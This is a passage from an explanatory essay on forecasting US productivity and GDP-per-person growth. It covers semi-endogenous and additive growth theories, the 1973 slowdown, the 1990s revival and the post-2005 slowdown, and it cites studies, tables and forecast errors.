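That conclusion implies that growth will eventually slow. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of researchers in the five largest rich economies grew by 4.8 percent a year, while their workforce grew by only 1.2 percent. The rest came from a more than fourfold increase in the share of workers doing research. Average schooling among American adults also rose, from about 8.5 to 12.5 years. Neither the research share nor years of schooling can rise forever, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent and schooling is limited by lifespan.

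Jones calculated how much of American growth came from each source, assuming that an extra year of schooling raises output per worker by 7 percent. Fernald and Jones later updated the calculation in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, using a broader measure of skills that grew more slowly than years of schooling. The table gives contributions to annual growth in output per hour, in percentage points.

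| Source of growth | Jones, 1950–93 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Rising share of people in research | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Growing population or workforce in the research countries | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Capital and other | 0.1 | about 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the contribution from population can last indefinitely. On these figures, long-run growth would be 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year, and GDP per person would take 140 to 230 years to double instead of 35.

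Jones distinguishes a balanced growth path, which an economy can follow forever, from a constant growth path, where growth is steady only because some of its sources keep rising. The two look identical on a chart of GDP per person. He thinks the United States has been on a constant growth path for at least fifty years and perhaps a century.

The theory doesn't give a date for the slowdown. If the share of people in research stopped rising, TFP growth would halve in about 26 years on Jones's middle assumptions, but other plausible values give anything from 3 to 82 years. There are also several reasons why the slowdown might be far off:

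- By the official definition, researchers made up less than 1 percent of the workforce in 1993, so their share has a lot of room to rise.
- China and India have more than a third of the world's population and had contributed little to frontier research. Fernald and Jones note that China produced almost no science and engineering PhDs in 1978 but 25 percent more than the United States by 2010.
- Other sources of growth may take over. In the nineteenth century, American growth depended heavily on a rising investment rate. That rise ended, but growth didn't fall, because education and research were expanding.
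- The value of φ may change. Ideas could become easier to find after a long period of becoming harder, or run out altogether.

Education is the source of growth closest to its limit. Years of schooling rose steadily for Americans born in the first half of the twentieth century and more slowly for those born later. By 2014, they had stopped rising for the most recent generations in the data.

### The slowdown that had not arrived by 2000

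Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, argued that existing data already contradicted semi-endogenous theory. (Howitt helped create one of the original research-based models.) The number of researchers was still rising, but its growth rate had fallen by more than two-thirds since 1953. If steady growth in ideas requires steady growth in the number of researchers, TFP growth should eventually have fallen too. Instead, it had no overall trend from 1950 to 2000 and rose in the last 25 years of that period.

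They favoured another revision of the original theory, which they call Schumpeterian. In this version, a larger economy has more products, so researchers are spread over more projects. Growth depends on research effort per product, which can be approximated by R&D spending as a share of GDP. That share stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent in the United States from 1957 to 2000. The theory therefore implies roughly constant growth as long as the share stays near that level.

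Ha and Howitt compared the theories' forecasts by fitting both to data from 1953 to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, and projecting TFP to 2000. They did this in three ways for each end date. The average error was 8.5 percent for semi-endogenous theory and 4.4 percent for Schumpeterian theory. Semi-endogenous theory did worse in eleven of the twelve comparisons because it kept predicting a slowdown while growth was picking up.

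This is good evidence against using semi-endogenous theory to time a slowdown, but weaker evidence for the rival Schumpeterian theory. Both sets of forecasts used the actual later figures for research, which nobody would have had at the time. Over the whole period, a constant growth rate fitted TFP with an error of 4.7 percent. The two theories did only slightly better, even with data on research, with errors of 4.5 percent for the Schumpeterian theory and 4.4 percent for the semi-endogenous one.

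The result also depends partly on what counts as research. If military and space programmes are excluded, growth in the number of researchers had no significant downward trend, while R&D as a share of GDP rose significantly. Both findings favour semi-endogenous theory, although its forecasts were still about twice as far off as the rival theory's. Ha and Howitt object that excluding these programmes would ignore the military origins of much of the computer industry.

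Their data also end in 2000, during a boom. The weak growth since 2007 fits the semi-endogenous forecast better, but one slow period that began with a financial crisis cannot show that a shortage of new researchers caused the slowdown.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared growth with the number of researchers behind it, both for the whole economy and in case studies of particular technologies. They concluded that research productivity was falling. In Jones's earlier figures, the number of researchers grew 4.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1993, or about eightfold in total. If TFP growth stayed the same, growth per researcher fell by seven eighths, halving roughly every 14 years.

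Some of the fall may be measurement error. Official figures count formal R&D and miss much of the work of small firms and individual inventors. If research moved from workshops into laboratories, the official count would rise faster than actual effort. How researchers train may also explain some of the fall. Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new.

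Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, describes two later responses. Alexey Guzey and colleagues showed in 2021 that the conclusion of Bloom and his co-authors is sensitive to the choice of productivity measure, and that many of the series do not appear to grow exponentially. Peter Kruse-Andersen estimated growth models in a 2022 working paper, and the results favoured the semi-endogenous kind.

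Bloom's finding that growth per researcher has fallen is compatible with both revisions of the theory, the one in which ideas get harder to find and the one in which researchers are spread over more products, so it does not show which is right. The long-run forecasts differ mainly because of φ, and economists disagree about its value. Fernald and Jones consider a negative value reasonable for the past, and Philippon's results suggest zero. Ha and Howitt cite a study of 41 countries by Hulya Ulku that found almost exactly 1.

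### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon questions whether growth is exponential. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, he finds that it rises by about 0.025 every year. That is 2.5 percent growth in the first year but 1 percent sixty years later, when TFP has reached 2.5. On this view, the productivity slowdown needs no special explanation, because the same yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

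In his simplest test, he fits two rules to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, the first half of the post-war record, and extends both to 2019. One rule adds a constant amount each year, and the other adds a constant percentage. The additive rule stays close to actual TFP, while the percentage rule ends far too high.

Philippon also tested forecasts made throughout the post-war period, using only the data available up to each date. Ten years ahead, the typical error was 4.7 percent of average TFP for the additive rule and 6.4 percent for the percentage rule. Twenty years ahead, the errors were 6.9 and 11.2 percent. To check whether the additive rule had just been lucky, he simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. The additive rule's ten-year error was lower by at least 1.5 points in only 2 percent of them, or 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow down.

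In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) start with a strong prior belief in exponential growth, but by 2022 the data have shifted their belief almost entirely to the additive rule. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones cited so far.) They acknowledge that they could not reject a rule between the two. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe the data from other countries as consistent with additive growth.

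These results are stronger evidence against extrapolating recent TFP growth than against the 2 percent trend. Philippon's percentage rule takes its growth rate from 1947–83 in the first test and mostly from the previous ten or twenty years in the second, so it projects booms into the future. For GDP per person, the average growth rate since 1870 was a much better guide in 1970 to later growth than the post-war rate. GDP per person can also grow faster than TFP when more people take jobs or stay longer in school.

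The additive rule has a worse problem before the war, because Philippon finds a break around 1930, after which the yearly gains in American TFP were roughly three times as large. Neither rule predicts the break, but the additive one would have missed by more. Philippon approximates TFP in early periods by raising GDP per person to the power of two thirds. Applying the same approximation to the American figures for 1880 and 1929 and extending the average yearly gain gives a forecast for GDP per person in 1987 of about $12,600 in 2000 dollars. Extending the average percentage growth gives $17,100, and the actual figure was $26,725.

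When TFP rises by a fixed amount each year, GDP per person rises by a growing amount, because higher TFP also leads to more capital. With a capital weight of one third, GDP per person is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5. Philippon starts from a TFP level of 3 in 2020 and compares fixed gains of 0.027 a year with growth of 1.2 percent a year. With a constant population, GDP in 2060 is 1.6 times its 2020 level under fixed gains and 2 times under percentage growth. By 2100, it is 2.3 times its 2020 level under fixed gains and 4.2 times under percentage growth.

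The next table starts from GDP per person of $69,750 in 2025, in 2017 dollars, and applies these rules, the 2 percent trend, and the lower of the two semi-endogenous long-run rates.

| Rule | Average growth, 2025–2100 | GDP per person in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent trend | 2.0% | $308,000 |
| TFP grows 1.2 percent a year | 1.8% | $267,000 |
| TFP rises by 0.027 a year | 1.0% | $147,000 |
| Semi-endogenous long-run rate, starting at once | 0.3% | $87,000 |

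The last row is closer to a lower limit than a forecast, because the theory implies a gradual slowdown. The additive forecast assumes no new break before 2100, a strong assumption even on Philippon's own account. Using British data for the earlier centuries, he finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930 that each raised the yearly gains, and he links them to industrial revolutions. He puts the chance of a new break at no more than 1 percent a year. At 1 percent, at least one break by 2100 would be slightly more likely than not.

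Philippon recognises that additive growth does not resolve the puzzle of falling research productivity either. If eight times as many researchers add the same amount to TFP each year, each adds an eighth as much as before.

### A straight line made of offsetting forces

If Jones is right, the 2 percent trend exists because research effort and schooling rose about fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Extrapolation works well while they keep rising that fast, but the growth rate is little help in predicting when they will stop.

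Suppose education stopped contributing its 0.6 points tomorrow and nothing replaced it. Annual growth has had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points since World War II, so if shocks are independent from year to year, the shortfall in average growth would take about 75 years to reach two standard errors. By then the old trend line would be more than 50 percent too high.

Data on schooling and research can give an earlier warning, but the warning may be false. Someone who forecast slower TFP growth in 1980 because growth in the number of researchers was slowing would have been wrong for the next twenty years. Extrapolating the trend beat this kind of reasoning partly because it didn't require a view on which sources of growth were running out or what might replace them.

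For the same reason, the trend is weak evidence about what would happen if research effort grew much faster, for example because machines took over the work. The number of researchers grew by about 5 percent a year while GDP per person grew by about 2 percent, so the record does not show how fast GDP per person would grow if research effort grew by 20 or 50 percent a year.

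## The slowdown of 1973

Around 1973, growth in American labour productivity fell by half and stayed low for more than twenty years. The table gives Jones's figures for private business. The last three columns are contributions to growth in output per hour, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Output per hour | Capital relative to output | Makeup of the workforce | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
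| 1948–73 | 3.3% | −0.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 1973–90 | 1.6% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1990–95 | 1.6% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Output per hour doubled every 21 years at the old rate and would take 44 years to double at the new one. Growth accounting attributes the whole slowdown to TFP, but because TFP is a residual, this doesn't explain the cause. Edward Denison, a pioneer of the method, used a narrower definition of TFP and found an even starker slowdown. Reed College's *Case of the Day* gives his estimates as 1.66 percent a year for 1948–73 and 0.08 percent for 1973–82, though the second period ends in a deep recession, which exaggerates the slowdown.

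Growth in GDP per person slowed much less than growth in output per hour. It fell by 0.7 percentage points, from 2.50 percent a year in 1950–73 to 1.82 percent in 1973–95, while growth in output per hour fell by 1.7 points.

### Why GDP per person slowed less

GDP per person grew 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than business output per hour before 1973, and about 0.2 points faster afterwards. The productivity figures leave out government in both periods, so most of the one-point change must come from hours worked per person.

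Hours per person had been falling because work weeks were getting shorter and the baby boom had raised the share of children in the population. From the late 1960s those children reached working age, and women took paid jobs in much larger numbers. About 45 percent of women aged 16 and over were in the labour force in 1973, and 59 percent in 1995. GDP per person stayed fairly close to its long-run trend partly because a larger share of people were working, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

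### Extrapolations made in 1973

Suppose a forecaster in 1973 extended the post-war growth rate of 2.50 percent to 2007. GDP per person actually grew 1.93 percent a year over those 34 years, so the ratio of forecast to outcome is

(1.0250 / 1.0193)^34 ≈ 1.21

and the forecast is 21 percent too high. Jones's figures imply average growth of 2.06 percent for 1870–1973. Extending that rate instead gives

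(1.0206 / 1.0193)^34 ≈ 1.04

or an overshoot of only 4 percent. The table adds two windows in between, and carries all four forecasts on to 2025.

| Years averaged | Growth rate | Too high by 2007 | Too high by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 2.50% | 21% | 49% |
| 1929–73 | 2.46% | 19% | 47% |
| 1900–73 | 2.20% | 9% | 28% |
| 1870–1973 | 2.06% | 4% | 20% |

Longer windows gave better forecasts because they included the slower decades before 1929. Starting the window in 1929 nearly doubles its length but barely improves the forecast, because growth from 1929 to 1973 was almost as fast as in the post-war boom. The long-run forecast made from 1970 did better than the one made from 1973 because 1973 was a boom year, which made the starting level high.

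The same lesson holds for output per hour. Extending the 3.3 percent growth rate from 1973 to 1995 gives a 1995 forecast that is 44 percent too high. *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* (Nordhaus, 1972) quotes John Kendrick's estimates of 1.7 percent a year for 1899–1929 and 2.4 percent for 1929–57, which average about 2.0 percent. Extending that average over the same period would have given a forecast roughly 9 percent too high, although Kendrick's figures don't cover exactly the same part of the economy.

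For Japan, extending the growth of 1955–70 produced a forecast ten times too high for 2008. Extending the 1874–1970 average of about 2.4 percent a year from the 1970 level overshoots by only about 5 percent. That accuracy is partly luck, since the long average mixes slow early growth with a catch-up boom that happened to be nearly over. But using a long window does protect a forecaster from treating a boom as normal, although it also delays the response when growth has changed permanently.

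### What forecasters expected

Dating the slowdown to 1973 is partly a convention. In 1972, Nordhaus was already writing about a slowdown. After correcting for the business cycle, he found that output per hour in the whole economy had grown 3.2 percent a year in 1948–55, 2.5 percent in 1955–65 and 2.0 percent in 1965–71.

Nordhaus attributed most of this slowdown to changes in where people worked. In 1948 farm work made up 18 percent of all hours worked, and an hour of it produced about a third as much as the average hour. Each worker who left a farm for an average job therefore raised national productivity, even if neither industry improved. By 1971 farm work made up only 5 percent of hours, so few workers were left to make this move, and employment was shifting towards services and government, where measured output per hour was low. Nordhaus took the weak growth since 1965 as the new norm.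 Assuming that each industry kept its own past growth rate, he forecast that output per hour would grow 2.1 percent a year in 1971–80. George Perry, another economist, thought the years since 1965 were an exception and expected 2.86 percent.

Nordhaus was closer, but still too optimistic. Business output per hour grew 1.6 percent a year after 1973, and productivity in the whole economy usually grows more slowly than that. He also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall slightly by 1980, but it rose by more than three percentage points. The two errors partly offset each other. He forecast total output growth of about 3.4 percent a year, compared with an official estimate of 4.3 percent, and real GDP grew about 2.9 percent a year from 1972 to 1980. His structural forecast beat extrapolation of the post-war rate, although its mechanism explains little of the later slowdown,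 in which productivity growth also fell within industries.

Social Security, the federal pension programme, needs forecasts 75 years ahead. In 1972 and 1973 its trustees assumed that wages would grow 5 percent a year and prices 2.75 percent, according to *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund* (Robinson 2023). That implies real wage growth of a little over 2 percent a year, and real wages tend to follow productivity in the long run. In 1974 the trustees lowered their assumption for real wage growth to 2 percent. The Senate Finance Committee's *Report of the Panel on Social Security Financing* (1975) called this reasonable and said that the panel would otherwise have chosen a lower figure, perhaps 1.75 percent. The panel had fitted a trend of 1.8 percent to wages from 1955 to 1972, so its data ended just before the slowdown.

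The error was expensive because a 1972 law had made pensions depend on wage growth. Initial pensions would keep pace with wages only if wages grew nearly twice as fast as prices. Inflation then rose and real wages stagnated. Between 1973 and 1977 the projected long-run cost of pensions rose from under 13 percent to more than 26 percent of taxable wages, and Congress had to replace the formula. Slow wage growth was only one cause of the increase, because the trustees had also assumed 2.5 births per woman when birth rates were already falling.

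The trustees had cut their growth assumptions considerably by the end of the century, but by then growth had picked up again. The Washington think tank CEPR (2000) pointed out that the trustees' 1999 report assumed long-run productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year, when the average since 1996 had been 2.6 percent. The trustees had lowered their assumption for real wage growth to 0.9 percent a year. Over 75 years, the 1973 assumption would make real wages more than two and a half times as high as the 1999 assumption would.

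### Why a break is hard to see as it happens

Productivity growth jumps around from year to year, so one bad year could be noise or the start of a new trend. Statisticians call this a signal-extraction problem. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, describe it with two equations:

growth(t) = trend(t) + noise(t)

trend(t) = trend(t − 1) + shift(t)

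The forecaster sees only growth. If shifts and noise are random and independent, the best method is a simple rule known as the Kalman filter:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

The weight λ depends on φ, the variance of the shifts divided by the variance of the noise:

λ = (φ / 2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

Edge and colleagues use λ = 0.115, based on earlier estimates for GDP. This corresponds to φ of about 0.015, which means a typical yearly shift in the trend is about an eighth as large as the typical noise. If growth is two points below the current estimate, the forecaster should lower the estimate by only 0.23 points. After a lasting break, the rule closes 1 − (1 − λ)^n of the gap to the new trend in n years, or 46 percent after five years and 71 percent after ten. If the trend fell from 3.3 to 1.6 percent, the estimate would still be about 2.5 percent five years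 later.

A larger λ would make the estimate respond faster to lasting changes in growth, but also to more temporary ones. With λ at 0.22, the estimate drops from 2.8 percent in January 1974 to 1.3 percent a year later, then rises to 1.9 percent by 1977. Choosing λ is similar to choosing a window length, since a high value gives most of the weight to the last few years.

Edge and colleagues tested whether economists behaved this way by applying the rule to the productivity figures available each January. They compared the results with published estimates, including those of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president. The table shows estimates of trend growth in output per hour. The rule uses data for non-farm business, while the Council's estimates from the 1970s cover the whole economy.

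| January | Council | Updating rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 1974 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 1977 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 1979 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 1983 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 1986 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 1990 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1995 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 2.3% | 2.2% |

The Council took until 1979 to recognise the full size of the slowdown, and academic economists were no faster. Perry was still optimistic in 1977, and a consensus began to form only at the end of the decade. In 1980 Zvi Griliches, a leading researcher on productivity, wrote in *A Steepening Slide* that economists no longer disagreed about whether productivity had slowed since 1973.

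The Council took about as long to recognize the productivity revival of the 1990s as it had to recognize the slowdown. Most economists now date the revival to the middle of the decade, but the Council hardly changed its estimate until 2000, partly because early data understated growth. Productivity growth in 1996 was first reported as 0.7 percent, and two years later as 2.5 percent. In the 1970s, early data had made the slowdown look worse than it does in revised figures. The rule gives a trend of 1.9 percent for 1980 with revised data, instead of 1.4 percent.

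Edge and colleagues conclude that the rule describes economists' forecasts extremely well in both episodes. Their appendix shows that it fits less well between the two, though they don't address this in their argument. From 1983 to 1991, the Council's projections were 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points above the rule every year. Some of this gap may be because the projections then covered only the next six to nine years, and so could include a rebound from recession. But the Council also seems to have gone back to expecting faster growth after accepting the slowdown in 1979. It gave up that optimism only in the 1990s, shortly before growth revived.

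Even in hindsight, the evidence for a break is not conclusive. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break using data up to 2003. If there had been no break, the chance of a result as strong as the one they found would have been about 1 percent for business including farms, but about 10 percent for non-farm business, which many statisticians would not accept as evidence.

Better data would prevent only some of the changes in estimates of trend productivity growth. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) used hundreds of past releases of the productivity figures to study why these estimates change. Revisions to old data mattered, but the largest changes came from growth in later years, which nobody could have known in advance. The paper also shows that an estimate can still be changing two decades later. The Congressional Budget Office first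 estimated the underlying growth of TFP for 1999 at 1.3 percent, and in 2021 it raised that estimate to about 2.6 percent.

Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella are more hopeful in *Following the Trend*. They report that a model that combines many economic series detects shifts in long-run growth promptly, even when given only the data available at the time. But the model's designers already knew about the shifts it had to find, so the next shift will be a better test.

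### The search for a cause

Oil was the obvious explanation, because Arab producers imposed their embargo in October 1973. The best evidence comes from Nordhaus, who returned to the subject three decades later and compared productivity growth by industry in 1959–73 and 1973–95. The largest slowdowns were in pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction. Industries that the energy crises hit hard accounted for about two-thirds of the total slowdown, according to *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005), NBER's summary of his study.

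The pattern is strong, but it doesn't show that high prices were the cause in each industry. Output per hour in oil extraction could also have fallen because the best wells were running dry. The timing is also a problem, because productivity growth began falling before the embargo and did not recover until nine years after oil prices collapsed in 1986.

Slower growth in research spending before 1973 was another possible cause of the slowdown. In *R&D and the Productivity Slowdown*, Griliches asked whether it could explain all or part of the slowdown and answered "probably not".

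Regulation seems too small a factor to explain the slowdown. The 1975 Senate panel put the loss from environmental protection at 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, while business productivity growth slowed by 1.7 points. Growth also fell in Japan and Western Europe, which American rules can't explain, although those countries also had less catching up left to do by then.

Some economists suspected that growth had continued but been mismeasured. Baily and Gordon, in *Measurement Issues*, found that productivity outside manufacturing had hardly grown since 1973, while in manufacturing it grew faster in 1979–87 than in the boom of 1948–73. Services are harder to measure than factory goods, so this pattern could reflect either mismeasurement or real stagnation in services. Nordhaus's later study, *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown*, concludes that the slowdown has survived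 three decades of scrutiny and data revisions, though its size depends on the measure. Weighting industries by their share of spending gives a slowdown of 0.69 points, 0.17 points less than the figure for total productivity.

Robert Gordon later attributed the slowdown to the end of a run of great inventions, including electricity and the internal combustion engine, which he argued had been used up by the early 1970s. The National Interest's *What We Can Learn From America's 1970s and 2000s Economic Slowdowns* describes this as the end of a "special century" of fast progress. The idea fits how long the slowdown lasted better than oil does, but it is hard to test because nobody has an independent measure of how much more growth a set of inventions can produce. Nordhaus's figures, which go back to 1889, also show a larger slowdown that began in the early 1900s. Electricity and cars were only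 starting to spread then, so productivity growth can slow sharply during such a run.

Jones wrote in 2015 that the causes of the slowdown were still "not convincingly pinned down". Forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s who blamed oil had reason to expect a recovery after 1986, while those who blamed the exhaustion of great inventions had reason to expect none. Growth stayed slow until 1995 and then revived for about a decade.

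## The revival of 1995 and the slowdown after 2005

Growth in American output per hour sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about ten years later. Jones gives these figures for private business. The last three columns are contributions to growth in percentage points a year.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP | Capital relative to output | Makeup of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–95 | 1.6% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
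| 1995–2000 | 3.0% | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2007–13 | 1.7% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

As in 1973, both changes came from TFP. By 2007 output per hour was about 15 percent higher than it would have been if it had kept growing at 1.6 percent a year from 1995. After that it grew at almost the same rate as before 1995, so in hindsight the revival looks like a one-time rise in its level, spread over about a decade.

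The revival was smaller in GDP per person, which grew 2.13 percent a year in 1995–2007, compared with 1.82 percent in 1973–95. In 2001–07 it grew only 1.72 percent a year, though output per hour was still growing fast. This was partly because the share of adults in the labour force had begun to fall, after rising for decades and raising GDP per person.

### Computers and the revival

In Oliner and Sichel's growth-accounting estimates, IT accounts for the whole revival. Its contribution roughly doubled in the late 1990s, while growth from everything else hardly changed. The IT industry became much better at making computers, and other firms bought far more of them as prices fell.

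The years after 2000 are harder to explain, because output per hour kept growing at almost its late-1990s rate even though the technology boom had collapsed. Fernald, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009*, report that investment in software, research and other intellectual property grew 8.1 percent a year in 1975–2000 but only 3.5 percent in 2000–07.

The same economists suggest an answer in a shorter account, *The Disappointing Recovery in U.S. Output after 2009* (2018). Firms used their new equipment to make one-off gains, such as those from reorganising retailing, and by the mid-2000s they had made the easy ones. This would fit the history of electricity, where the largest gains also came from reorganisation. But the economists reach this explanation mainly by ruling out others. For example, they found no link between an industry's productivity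 growth and changes in the federal regulations that applied to it.

### A slowdown that began before the crisis

The financial crisis of 2008 is the obvious suspect for the slow growth that followed, and John Fernald's work is the main evidence against it. He and his colleagues first remove the effects of the business cycle with a rule called Okun's law, which relates growth to changes in unemployment:

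growth(t) = trend(t) + β × change in unemployment(t) + other(t)

For business output per person, β is about −2, so a one-point fall in the unemployment rate normally comes with about 2 percent more output per person. Output per person grew 1.72 percent a year from 2009 to 2016, but unemployment fell by about five points over those years, and that fall accounts for all but 0.26 percentage points of the annual growth.

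They then looked for lasting changes in TFP growth after the same adjustment. With data from 1956 to 2016, the best-fitting dates for three breaks were 1973, 1995 and early 2006. If the average had never changed, a result this strong would occur about 1 percent of the time. But most of that evidence comes from the 1973 break. In data from 1981 on, the same test gives a result that would occur 25 percent of the time without any breaks.

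Another of their methods, which lets the trend drift gradually, estimates that trend TFP growth fell by 0.72 percentage points between about 2000 and 2007, with a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 0.32 and 1.27. The best estimates all put the slowdown before the recession, but they are imprecise. The recession began in December 2007, so it can't have started a slowdown that was already under way, though it could have worsened or prolonged it.

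### Forecasts from before the crisis

Professional forecasters expected the boom to last. In a regular survey, their median ten-year forecast of productivity growth rose sharply between 1999 and 2000 and stayed near 2.5 percent a year until 2006. These forecasts roughly followed average growth over the previous ten years, so in practice the forecasters were extrapolating from a short window.

That worked well in 2000, because output per hour grew about 2.4 percent a year over the next decade, but it worked badly in 2006. Output per hour grew about 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and at that rate the 2006 forecast would have been 10 percent too high after ten years. A forecast based on average growth since 1947, about 2.3 percent a year on current data, would have been 8 percent too high, so the longer window was again slightly better.

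The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes ten-year economic projections for Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Term Economic Growth and Budget Projections*, the CBO bases these on a likely long-term growth rate and doesn't try to predict recessions. Fernald and Jones write that it typically assumed TFP would grow at its average rate since 1948. So the CBO also extrapolated trends, but in the sources of growth instead of the total.

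The agency projects potential output, meaning the most the economy can produce without overheating. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, compares the CBO's 2008 projection with its 2017 estimate for the same quarters and with actual GDP, all as index numbers:

| Quarter | Potential, projected in 2008 | Potential, estimated in 2017 | Actual output | Actual compared with 2008 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
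| 2013, first | 117.9 | 108.8 | 105.3 | 11% lower |
| 2014, fourth | 123.2 | 111.8 | 110.2 | 11% lower |
| 2016, third | 128.5 | 115.1 | 114.0 | 11% lower |

Output grew 2.3 percent a year between the first and last of these quarters, which closed none of the gap. The gap narrowed because the CBO lowered its estimate of potential output in stages until it nearly met actual output. Between January 2007 and February 2014, the CBO cut its projection for 2017 by 7.3 percent, as quoted in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. The total cut later reached about 9 percent, according to Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report*. In a review of its own record, CBO (2017) acknowledged a tendency to overestimate longer-term trends.

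A plain 2 percent line for GDP per person did about as badly. A line starting in 2007 was too high from the start of the recession, and actual GDP per person was 10 percent below it by 2014 and 12 percent below by 2025. The line does worse if it starts in the boom year of 2000, when GDP per person was $44,721 in 2009 dollars, according to the R Street Institute's *The new century brings remarkable downshift in per-capita GDP growth*. Actual GDP per person was about 15 percent below that line by 2015 and 15 to 17 percent below in 2025, depending on how one links the older and newer data.

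### Productivity, workforce or recession

More than nine tenths of the CBO's 11 percent miss in 2016 corresponds to its later cut to its estimate of potential output, and the rest is the gap between actual output and the new estimate. Estimates of potential depend partly on recent output, so the cut doesn't prove that the loss is permanent or that the recession hardly mattered in the long run. *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate, 2018) shows that such estimates respond gradually to temporary shocks as well as permanent ones.

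Fernald and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the recovery of 2009–16 with the three before it, after adjusting each for unemployment. Business output per person grew 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than in the earlier recoveries, so by 2016 it was 13.5 percent below where their pace would have taken it. The table breaks down that shortfall. The parts combine by multiplication, so they don't sum exactly to the total.

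| Source | Shortfall by 2016 |
|---|---|
| TFP | 7.0% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 6.1% |
| Capital relative to output | 0.6% |
| Skills and experience of workers | 0.4% |
| Hours per worker and other job measures | −1.1% |
| Total | 13.5% |

The recession has no row of its own because unemployment was back to normal by 2016. It still greatly reduced output until then, and weak government spending slowed the recovery.

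The share of adults in the labour force probably explains less of the CBO's error than of the 13.5 percent, and productivity probably explains more. The earlier recoveries include the 1980s, when women were still entering the workforce in large numbers, and by 2006 the CBO had already forecast that the share would fall as baby boomers retired.

A second calculation in the study supports this. It uses data up to mid-2009 to forecast the recovery, including the effects of ageing. Output per hour was forecast to grow 2.07 percent a year but grew only 1.09 percent. Hours per person grew 0.72 points a year faster than forecast. These errors mostly cancelled, as they had in the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, so the forecast for output per person was only 0.27 points a year too high.

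Earlier studies assigned the recession a larger role. In 2012 Fernald attributed half or more of the shortfall from the pre-recession trend to lower potential output, caused partly by weak investment that had slowed the growth of capital. The CBO attributed about two-thirds of the unusually slow growth in the first three years of recovery to potential output.

The main disagreement is about investment. CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* blames years of weak demand after the housing bubble collapsed. It compares the CBO's estimates with those from a decade earlier and finds that weak investment took 0.37 percentage points off annual growth in potential business output, compared with only 0.17 for slower TFP growth. Fernald and colleagues see weak investment mostly as a result of slow growth, since a firm that expects to sell less needs fewer machines. By 2016 the ratio of capital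 to output had returned to its usual trend. They concede that it should have risen above that trend, because an economy needs less new investment to keep capital in line with output when its productivity and workforce grow more slowly. Some shortage of capital may therefore have remained, and rising market power is one possible reason.

### Could free digital goods be hiding the growth?

Search engines, maps, video and social media spread while measured growth slowed. If the value GDP leaves out grew fast enough, the slowdown could be an illusion.

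Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the accounts missed more growth after the mid-2000s than before. Fernald and colleagues review three studies of this. The first, by David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, and the second, by Syverson, found no evidence that the mismeasurement of technology had worsened. The third, by Philippe Aghion and others, found a modest increase in missed growth from new and better products, but it was small compared with the slowdown. The economy's shift towards services that are hard to measure, such as health care, does not explain much either, because productivity growth slowed across most industries.

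The missing output would also have to be very large. GDP per person was $90,012 in 2025, in that year's dollars. Returning it to the 2 percent line drawn from 2007 would take about $12,000 more per person, or $48,000 for a family of four. The family would have to get that much value every year from free services and other uncounted gains, on top of whatever the accounts already missed in 2007. Some people might value the whole internet that highly, but much of it already existed in 2007.

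### A lower line or a flatter one

US GDP per person has not returned to its old trend line. It may have dropped to a lower parallel line or moved to a flatter one, and both readings fit the figures reasonably well. Of the 12 percent gap below the line from 2007, 10 points had opened by 2014. GDP per person then grew 1.8 percent a year up to 2025, almost as fast as the old trend. But if the recession years are counted as part of the new trend, growth since 2007 has been only 1.3 percent a year.

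Growth varies too much from year to year to show soon whether the true rate is 1.3 or 2 percent. Annual growth has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the 1.8 percent average for the eleven years from 2014 to 2025 has a standard error of about 0.8 points and is compatible with either rate. Distinguishing the two at two standard errors would take about 55 years of data. GDP per person in 2100 would be $308,000 at 2 percent but $184,000 at 1.3 percent, in 2017 dollars.

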